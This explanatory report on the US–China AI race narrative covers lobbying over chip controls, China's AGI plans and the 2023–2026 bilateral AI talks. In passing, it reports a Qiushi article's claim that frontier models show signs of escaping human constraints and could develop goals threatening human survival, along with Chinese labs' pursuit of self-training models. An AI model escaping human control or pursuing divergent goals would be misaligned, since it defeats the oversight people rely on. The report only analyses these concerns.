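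Trump told the United Nations on September 22 that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Around the same time, he said that the winner of the AI race would gain a decisive global advantage (Innocent 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). A week later, the White House announced an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (*Fact Sheet* 2026). The claim that whoever wins AI wins is nearly true by definition. Because it leaves winning undefined, it suits both people who expect superintelligence within two years and people who mainly want to sell chips.

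### One goal, opposite policies

AI companies and investors agree that the United States should beat China, but they have drawn very different conclusions from it. These are some of the positions that Transformer describes:

| Who | What they wanted | Why they said it would help against China |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter export controls on chips | China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first |
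| Nvidia | Fewer limits on chip sales | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | The country that puts new technology to military use fastest will win wars |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds | No patchwork of state AI laws | Uncoordinated state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead |

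The disagreement over chips partly reflects a disagreement about when, or whether, AGI will arrive. If AGI is two years away, stopping China from buying the best chips now could decide who gets there first, because China would have little time to build a chip industry good enough to replace them. If AGI is decades away or never comes, China has that time, and export controls give its chipmakers a guaranteed market at home. Sacks made this second argument when he said it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own.

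But the companies' answers also closely match their business interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues for selling them to China, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, argues for restricting what those labs can buy. Both cite competition with China, so that argument can't settle which of them is right. Officials have to judge how close AGI is and how quickly China could replace American chips, and much of the advice they get on both questions comes from companies with a stake in the answer.

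The argument against regulation is weaker. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. To show that this would let China take the lead, opponents needed to estimate how much testing would delay American labs and compare that delay with the American lead. A two-week delay would matter little if American labs were six months ahead.

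The argument remained popular with campaigners. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Zuckerberg was still making the argument in August 2026, when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

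### Commercial interest, sincere belief and security

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and three colleagues, makes the most detailed case that companies built up the race narrative for their own benefit. They trace how the technology industry used competition with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article, which is largely based on the paper, so the two are not independent.

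Their history draws on congressional testimony, advertisements, submissions to government, contracts and the careers of officials. For example, Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology adviser to Trump, was a managing director at Scale AI. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. This evidence shows that people who would profit from a race had good access to the officials who declared one, but it can't show how many of those officials would have believed in a race anyway.

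Other researchers have found a similar pattern without relying on the same paper. A team led by Abeba Birhane found that large AI companies often claim that red tape harms the national interest, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*. The AI Now Institute, a research group strongly critical of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support.

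Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, writing in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a race to superintelligence. This is plausible for AGI, because officials had few ways to judge how near it was except by asking the people trying to build it. It is much less convincing for AI competition in general, because China wrote of seizing the initiative in its own 2017 plan.

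Commercial interest is also a poor explanation for the chip controls of 2022. They cost Nvidia sales, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tightening them. Security concerns explain the controls better, along with the belief of a few officials that advanced AI would soon matter enormously.

Sincere belief is hard to separate from self-interest, because both usually lead people to do the same things. For example, after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, and it reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He may have stood to gain from frightening people about China, but someone who truly expected AGI soon would also have made those investments.

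The slowdown Amodei called for in September 2026 would have limited Anthropic as well as its rivals, so his call is some evidence that he believed his own warnings. It is weaker evidence of his sincerity on China, since chip controls did Anthropic little harm and hurt its Chinese competitors.

Officials' worries about China probably came first, and companies then learned to use them. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done, a tactic that only works on people who are already worried. The companies' lobbying then helped turn a broad rivalry into a race to AGI, and it tied that race to requests, such as looser copyright rules, that had little to do with national security. Officials' worries alone would not have had either effect.

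Some of the narrative's promoters and critics also share a funder. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organizations that influenced the Biden administration's approach. It also gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Yet it is, as the article discloses, the main funder of Transformer, whose editor co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*. RAND has supplied both sides with arguments. Amodei credited a RAND draft for his "entente strategy", and RAND published Fearon's chapter on why nuclear weapons would still deter a country with superintelligence. Many people in this network agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic but disagree about whether trying to beat China makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

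## Is China racing towards the same goal?

The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI, but public evidence suggests that it mainly sees AI as a way to strengthen the economy and the state. There is little sign that it expects to dominate other countries permanently by building superintelligence first. Chinese AI companies are more ambitious, and several of their leaders say openly that they want to build AGI.

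### What Beijing has planned

China's broadest national AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. Transformer notes that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through every industry, mostly to boost a weak economy and cope with an aging population. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government wants AI in use across 90% of the economy by 2030, and that the United States has no similar goal.

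The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a chapter on computing power. But on AGI, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", wording that fits a research topic better than an urgent national project. Even this line is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could mean AI with many uses.

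The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If Chinese planners accept this comparison, they can tolerate having the second-best models as long as China uses them widely.

In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in a Communist Party journal, Yang (2026) writes that people want AI to extend human abilities and do not want a separate kind of mind. He hopes that China can stop relying on the Western method of piling up chips and electricity. He also admits that China lacks high-end training chips, so he may be presenting a constraint as a preference. He does want China to lead, and complains that its researchers are better at following others than at finding new approaches.

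Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, rejects the strong race narrative, in which China is racing to superintelligence and plans to turn it into "lasting geopolitical dominance". He does so in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) similarly calls the race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". Both dispute a specific claim, and China could still compete fiercely in AI without expecting any country to win permanently.

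Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party thinks about AI "in a very instrumental way", asking what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) also describes "an accelerating race to build the most powerful" systems. These views are compatible, because a government can want the best models for practical reasons, just as it wants the best aircraft.

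### Do China's chips and spending fit a race?

A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably concentrate its scarce chips in a few labs. Beijing has made no concerted move to do this, according to Transformer. This is good evidence that the government isn't rushing to build AGI, but weaker evidence that China as a whole isn't, because Washington hasn't pooled American labs' chips either and those labs are still trying to build superintelligence.

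Company spending is therefore more informative. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for this year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Zhipu (Z.ai) had raised about $2 billion in total when Transformer compared the two countries' labs, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at roughly 23 times China's. That ratio exaggerates the difference in effort because it leaves out state money.

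Chinese labs may also spend less because they have no choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for labs with fewer chips and less capital. If that is the main reason, they could behave more like American labs once they had the chips. Money is already less of an obstacle for some of them, judging by Zhipu's $65 billion valuation.

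China is working hard on its own chips. The Fudan scholars report that Chinese companies made more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, and that DeepSeek's V4 model can run on Huawei's chips. Beijing has also been wary of American chips. By May 2026, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The Fudan scholars blame the conditions that Washington attached, along with China's reluctance to depend on suppliers it doesn't trust.

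A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably have taken the chips and worried about dependence later. Beijing's caution makes more sense if China's leaders expect the competition to last for decades. But a strong domestic chip industry would also make it easier for them to race if they changed their minds.

### The case that China does want AGI

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), by Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, makes the most detailed opposing case. Johnson argues that spreading AI and pursuing AGI are two halves of one strategy, in which widespread use brings in money and political support, and frontier research gives China capabilities that nobody can cut off. If he is right, the AI+ Initiative's focus on applications is little evidence of whether Beijing also wants AGI.

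These are the main official statements in the dispute:

| Date | Statement | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | National AI plan | "General" AI models and theory as a research topic |
| October 2018 | Xi Jinping to the Politburo, the Party's top leaders | A call for disruptive breakthroughs, without the term AGI |
| May 2023 | Beijing city government | Support for "exploring new paths toward AGI" |
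| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | A call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI |
| April 2025 | Shanghai city government | A program for several kinds of AGI research |
| August 2025 | AI+ Initiative | Targets for using AI, with no reference to AGI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | A promise to "explore" paths to general AI |

The local programs are Johnson's best evidence because they name AGI explicitly. In 2020, for example, the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. But its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that bigger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI needs a body. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, also thinks AGI needs a body. An "AGI" grant in China may therefore pay for robots instead of the large language models that worry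 Washington.

Johnson's evidence about the national leadership is weaker. He writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". He also cites the industry ministry's 2025 instruction to coordinate "general large models", a phrase that covers ordinary chatbots. Xi's 2025 slogan translates more plainly as "seize the initiative and gain an advantage", which most leaders would say about an important industry. Xi spoke three months after the success of DeepSeek's R1, which had given China's leaders "a newly found confidence", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). Success could raise their ambitions further.

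The companies' aims are much clearer. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said "the ultimate goal" was superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu also want to build AGI. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and grand predictions help sales, so Wu's words deserve the same suspicion as Sam Altman's.

Newer statements describe Chinese companies' interest in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A contributor to ChinaFile writes that all the Chinese labs started chasing coding ability after Anthropic identified it as the key to self-improvement. Self-improvement is the first step in the argument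 that superintelligence would bring dominance, and Chinese labs are pursuing it whether or not Beijing believes the rest of the argument.

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. Wu is an obvious exception. If the impression is right, it isn't very comforting, because a lab can start a process of self-improvement without having thought much about where it leads.

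China and the United States are also competing over military AI, and this competition doesn't depend on either country believing in AGI. Another ChinaFile contributor considers it the most genuine race between the two, although most military uses don't exist yet. Anthropic's Mythos made the competition more urgent, especially in hacking. Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it. Chinese security contractors admitted they had nothing comparable, and some people in China called for offensive tools to match it. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said the winners would be those who used AI agents and computing power to build the next generation of attack and defense systems.

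### What changed in late 2026?

Chinese official language about the dangers of AI became much stronger in the second half of 2026. In July, Xi called for stronger awareness of AI's risks and for AI to be safe and controllable. Superintelligence was already a respectable topic by January, when the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation with the safety researcher Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to it.

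On November 16, the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

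The article doesn't change policy or call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Eleven days later, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) repeated the article's recommendations almost word for word, including that AI should always stay under human control, but left out its warning about human survival. Still, an editor at a Party journal would be unlikely to print that warning if the leadership considered it absurd. The warning also undermines VandeHei's claim, made two months earlier, that China doesn't get worked up about "humanity-ending rogue AI".

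Other Chinese writers remain unimpressed by the technology. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued in October that huge investment in AI had done little for productivity outside the technology industry. Zhou's *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026) describes a fierce contest in which the gap with the United States keeps narrowing, but it calls AI a tool and measures China's success by cheap open-weight models that anyone can use.

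Spending would be better evidence than essays, but public figures on it take longer to appear. The investment gap that the Fudan scholars cite comes from a report published in the spring, so it can't show whether Beijing changed course after the summer.

### How much can outsiders know?

Rendall and colleagues say that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". The Chinese state is secretive, and it could be hiding a project from its own planners as well as from foreigners.

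A large project would be hard to hide completely. It would need many chips, a lot of electricity and some of the country's best-known researchers, who would probably stop publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from American journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. China's leading labs still publish papers and the weights of many of their models, and Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

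Thousands of local officials in China use published plans to decide what to fund. If Beijing wanted the whole country to work towards superintelligence, it would probably have included that goal in the plans. But a small project inside one company or a military institute wouldn't need to appear in them.

China's reaction to the American lead in AI is another clue to its goals. At a Washington event described in *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the lead hadn't done more damage to relations. If Xi believed what American labs say about AI transforming the economy, Krejsa said, he should find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". The simplest answer is that in 2025 Xi didn't believe the labs. Alternatively, he may have believed them but expected China to catch up by copying, which would make the lead easier to bear.

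All of this is evidence about what China's leaders want now, but a government that isn't racing today might be racing next year. Its leaders could order companies to share chips much sooner than foreign analysts could revise their views.

### Could American racing cause a Chinese race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race narrative is dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling. If American officials believe that China is racing for permanent dominance, they will try to achieve it first. Chinese leaders will then see a rival seeking dominance over them and start racing too, which will seem to prove the Americans right. Rendall and colleagues agree that China might feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

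Some evidence supports the early part of this process. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The calls for offensive hacking tools after Mythos are another example of one country responding to the other's progress.

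The rest of the process hasn't visibly happened. Eight months after the Action Plan, China's leaders approved a Five-Year Plan in which they still promised only to "explore" general AI. Chinese companies have become more interested in self-improving AI, but they could be copying successful competitors, as companies everywhere do, without any push from Beijing.

Some American hawks would reply that China will race as soon as it understands what superintelligence could do, so American restraint would only waste a lead. They have a point, because Chinese leaders could react to what American models can do as well as to what American officials say. If an American lab built something close to superintelligence, calmer language from American officials probably wouldn't reassure them. The argument that American talk of a race is self-fulfilling is most convincing before then, while Chinese leaders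 are still deciding how seriously to take superintelligence.

### Why does China want AI under "human control"?

Chinese officials use "human control" to cover several worries, and a rogue superintelligence is only one of them. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and for the Party, security includes its own hold on power. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could enable "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political and ideological security. VandeHei concludes that the regime most fears AI turning against it. *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Puel, 2026) likewise treats China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from preserving the Party's control.

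This motive means Washington and Beijing have less in common than the shared phrase suggests, because American officials won't help the Party censor chatbots. But it also gives Beijing a selfish reason to prevent AI from escaping human control, since the Party would lose control of it too.

Social stability is another motive. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of losing work to AI has grown sharply over two years, and that the Party now also worries about this fear itself. Youth unemployment was already 19% in August 2026.

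Chinese scholars disagree about what there is to control. Yang thinks that AI has no consciousness or values of its own, so control is mainly a question of who uses it and for what. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, thinks that AI already reasons better than the best human minds and that people cannot accept being ruled by it. Because AI learns from people, he doubts that they can have a good relationship with it while they still deceive and fight one another.

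China's government also has diplomatic reasons to talk about safety. Qing uses the subject to attack unilateral export controls, blaming them for the lack of trust that blocks cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing also argues for giving developing countries a bigger say, a cause that China promotes through WAICO, the international AI organization it launched in July. Qing suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would be easy to agree on but wouldn't make frontier models safer.

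American critics suspect that Beijing will use safety talks as a pretext to complain about chips. A ChinaFile contributor accepts that this "may be true" but notes that China has also paid more attention to AI's risks as the models have improved. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, had already found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied up in geopolitical competition.

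Sheehan's 2026 article suggests that when Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, American experts can check their sincerity by asking how they test for it. The answers often make clear whether anyone has done the work. If the officials offer safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls, he thinks the United States should walk away.

China's domestic rules are better evidence than its speeches, because complying with them takes Chinese companies time and money. Over four years, regulators have made companies register and test their models, label AI-generated content and follow strict rules for companion chatbots. The earliest rules mostly aimed to control online information, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing fears losing control over AI itself. A better test will come if Zhipu gets its self-training model to work. If regulators then made the company prove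 that it could stop the model before letting it run, they would be taking their own journal's warning seriously.

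## What did official talks on AI achieve before 2026?

Official talks between the United States and China achieved very little on AI before 2026. The two governments signed one broad declaration alongside other countries, held one two-way meeting, and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. In 2025 they held no formal talks on AI risk.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris, and China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or failed to control them. They were most concerned about hacking and biotechnology.

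It was significant that the United States and China both signed a warning about losing control of AI, but they promised very little and required nothing of the labs. The signatories would study the risks together and write their own policies, accepting that "our approaches may differ".

The practical work took place on the second day, without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies that agreed to collaborate on testing new models for dangers to national security and society. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese lab. Governments would work with others that had "aligned interests", which in practice meant American allies and partners. They had a reason to leave China out, since testing whether a model can break into networks also shows how well it can do so.

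In October 2023, Xi Jinping had announced China's own plan, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024), was meant to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". China wanted the United Nations, where developing countries have a vote, to lead on global rules, rather than a group picked by Britain or the United States. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China did not sign the declaration, which had only 11 signatories, most of them Western.

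### Geneva, May 2024

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) describes this as one of three main agreements from the summit. The others were to restore contacts between the two militaries and to stop Chinese exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

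American and Chinese officials met in a Geneva hotel on May 14, 2024, to discuss AI. About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours (The Japan Times, 2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. He brought officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

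The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems. They had also been pressing China to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. They did not want to discuss chips. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", an official told reporters the day before the talks, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The official also ruled out joint research on frontier models.

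People who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, May 2026).

The two governments issued separate accounts afterwards. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) reported that the American side had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry said it had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to *China's readout* (2024), a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The two sides agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks, which had not been in dispute.

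American officials had said beforehand that they expected no concrete results from the Geneva talks, so the talks didn't fail by that standard. The meeting was supposed to be the first of several. A Chinese analyst called it "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" in Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts* but still thought a second round was likely. Biden had eight months left in office, and the second round never took place.

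### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time on November 16, 2024, in Lima, Peru. Their governments published differing accounts of the meeting, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
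|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Address AI's risks, improve AI safety and cooperation, promote "AI for good" | Increase cooperation, promote "AI for good" |
| Nuclear weapons | "Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same words |
| Other military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing |

The nuclear sentence was therefore the only point in both accounts that went beyond general support for cooperation. It took more than a year to negotiate, Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2026), writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He writes that the Chinese government distrusts American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it meant that China would visibly break with Moscow. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* adds that China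 had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. China had far fewer warheads than the United States and was quickly building more, so it had little reason to welcome talks that might lead to limits.

The statement committed each country only to having a person make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, although some news reports described it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets. The presidents also set up no way to check compliance. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, so the promise probably didn't require either military to change its plans.

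Jake Sullivan valued the agreement as a precedent. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said that "you need to start somewhere" and that the real danger was two nuclear powers being unable to agree on basically anything to do with AI or nuclear risk. This is a reasonable defense of a small agreement, but a precedent is only useful if someone builds on it. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

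Chips came up in Lima too. Xi attacked "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of technology. He also named China's right to development, along with Taiwan, among four red lines that the United States must not challenge.

### Paris, February 2025

France held the next summit in Paris, with India as co-host, on February 10 and 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. More than 1,000 people attended, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment and talk about AI's benefits, and the organizers replaced "safety" in the summit's name with "action". Vice President JD Vance represented the United States, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing came as Xi's special representative.

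China signed the final statement of the Paris AI summit, along with 57 other countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, but the United States and Britain did not. The American delegation reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to diversity and the environment. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported that the British government thought the statement avoided "harder questions" about national security.

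The list of signatories is a poor guide to who cared about AI safety. The statement is mostly about jobs, energy and access to AI (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety but made no new promises about frontier models. China gave up nothing by signing, and the United States, which did not sign, would have given up almost nothing.

Vance's speech is better evidence of what the new administration thought. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The Journal quoted him as saying that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety. It will be won by building." DeepSeek had released R1 only three weeks earlier, and Vance, without naming China, warned other countries that cheap technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

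### The pause in 2025

Sullivan says he told Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue with China, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". By July 2025 the White House had published a plan for winning the AI race. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China, calls the period between Geneva and the spring of 2026 a "two year freeze". The first eight months of that freeze were under Biden.

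Experts outside government kept meeting in what diplomats call Track 2 talks. The think tank Brookings and Tsinghua University held one of the longest-running series, on AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". These meetings gave the United States and China people who knew the subject and each other, but the talks could not commit either government to anything.

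### Why did so little come of the talks?

Participants and analysts most often blame chip controls. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". A country that is behind has good reason for this suspicion, because freezing both sides where they are preserves the leader's advantage. When the United States asked China to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, it was already using chip controls to try to slow Chinese AI, so even a sincere proposal would have looked like another attempt to slow it down.

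A column in Townhall (2026) argues instead that Geneva produced nothing because the United States had no leverage. This is hard to accept, since the Americans controlled access to chips that China badly wanted and chose not to trade it. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thinks they were right to refuse "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises. Whether or not he is right, the refusal left the Americans asking for cooperation while offering little that China wanted.

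Singer also blames mismatched delegations, with American technical experts facing Chinese foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The Chinese analyst at Geopolitechs similarly noted that Beijing put its department for relations with North America in charge, although its arms control department handled global AI negotiations. But the delegation also included officials from the ministries that regulate AI in China, so some of its members could probably have discussed safety if their instructions had allowed it. The mismatch looks more like a result of what Beijing wanted from the meeting than a separate cause of failure.

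American officials disagree about whether the Chinese delegation meant what it said. Sullivan thinks it did. He found Chinese officials less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, and believes that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi accepted the need for cooperation but felt much less urgency. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese are really uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He points out that leaders of Chinese labs complain openly about lacking the computing power to keep up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, goes further and expects that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith.

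The Geneva talks don't show whether Chinese officials really thought runaway AI was far-fetched or were only pretending to, because they would have changed the subject to chips either way. China's plans from 2025 and 2026, which barely mention AGI, fit Sullivan's view better. Remler's evidence is mostly about the labs rather than the government.

The Chinese also doubted American motives. According to the Geopolitechs analyst, some Chinese experts thought their country was already ahead on regulation because its law required companies to put their models through safety evaluations. American rules relied on voluntary promises and an executive order that could be revoked after the election, as it later was.

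As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a "winner-takes-all race". Sullivan remembers the Trump team's attitude a little differently, as "far more laissez-faire". Someone who dislikes regulation would have seen little point in safety talks even without a Chinese rival. Vance's speech in Paris expressed both the belief in a race and the dislike of regulation.

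### Was lab competition the cause?

General hostility between the United States and China would have made an AI dialogue fragile even if neither country had a frontier lab. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Kimmel lists earlier talks that broke down over unrelated crises. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate. When the United States found a Chinese spy balloon over its territory in 2023, the defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call.

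AI talks achieved less than the other two subjects that Biden and Xi agreed on at Woodside. Within a year, China had placed controls on 55 dangerous drugs and chemicals, and the two militaries had restarted several sets of regular talks. The AI talks had produced one meeting and one sentence. Hostility doesn't explain the gap, because the governments distrusted each other just as much on all three subjects. One difference is that officials had to create the AI dialogue, while the military talks only needed restarting. The other is that chips, China's main grievance about technology, were central to the AI talks.

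The labs had little direct part in the failure at Geneva. Neither delegation included a company, and nobody is known to have proposed a rule that would have slowed a lab down. Competition between governments over who could buy advanced chips did get in the way. Lab competition contributed indirectly, since some of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls were already thinking about AGI.

The race to AGI explains the two countries' silence on AI in 2025 better than hostility does. They were fighting a trade war that year, yet their officials met repeatedly to discuss trade, and Trump met Xi in South Korea in October. They could have added AI risk to the agenda. A change of president may account for part of the silence. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* points out that climate cooperation also shrank in Trump's first term, when it lost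 its political backing. No race to AGI was involved in that decline.

Competition between labs also helped to end the pause. In Geneva, the Americans had asked Chinese officials to worry about models that didn't exist yet. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had built one, Mythos, though the two governments still distrusted each other.

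## Why did Washington and Beijing start talking in 2026, and what did they agree?

The United States and China started talking about AI again in 2026 mainly because Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the White House five weeks before Trump was due in Beijing. By the end of November, they had agreed to hold an official dialogue and set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but it did not appear in any written statement.

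### How Mythos changed the White House's mind

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7. The model exposed major security flaws in software, and banks rushed to repair their systems. David Lawder of Reuters reported on May 14 that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to fix the flaws and planned to do the same with smaller ones.

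The banks' weaknesses seem to have changed Bessent's thinking. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that he was "spooked" after meeting the heads of the largest banks, and that he told colleagues the government should review new models before release. Silicon Valley objected, and in early May the White House sent the industry a memo promising that any review would be strictly voluntary.

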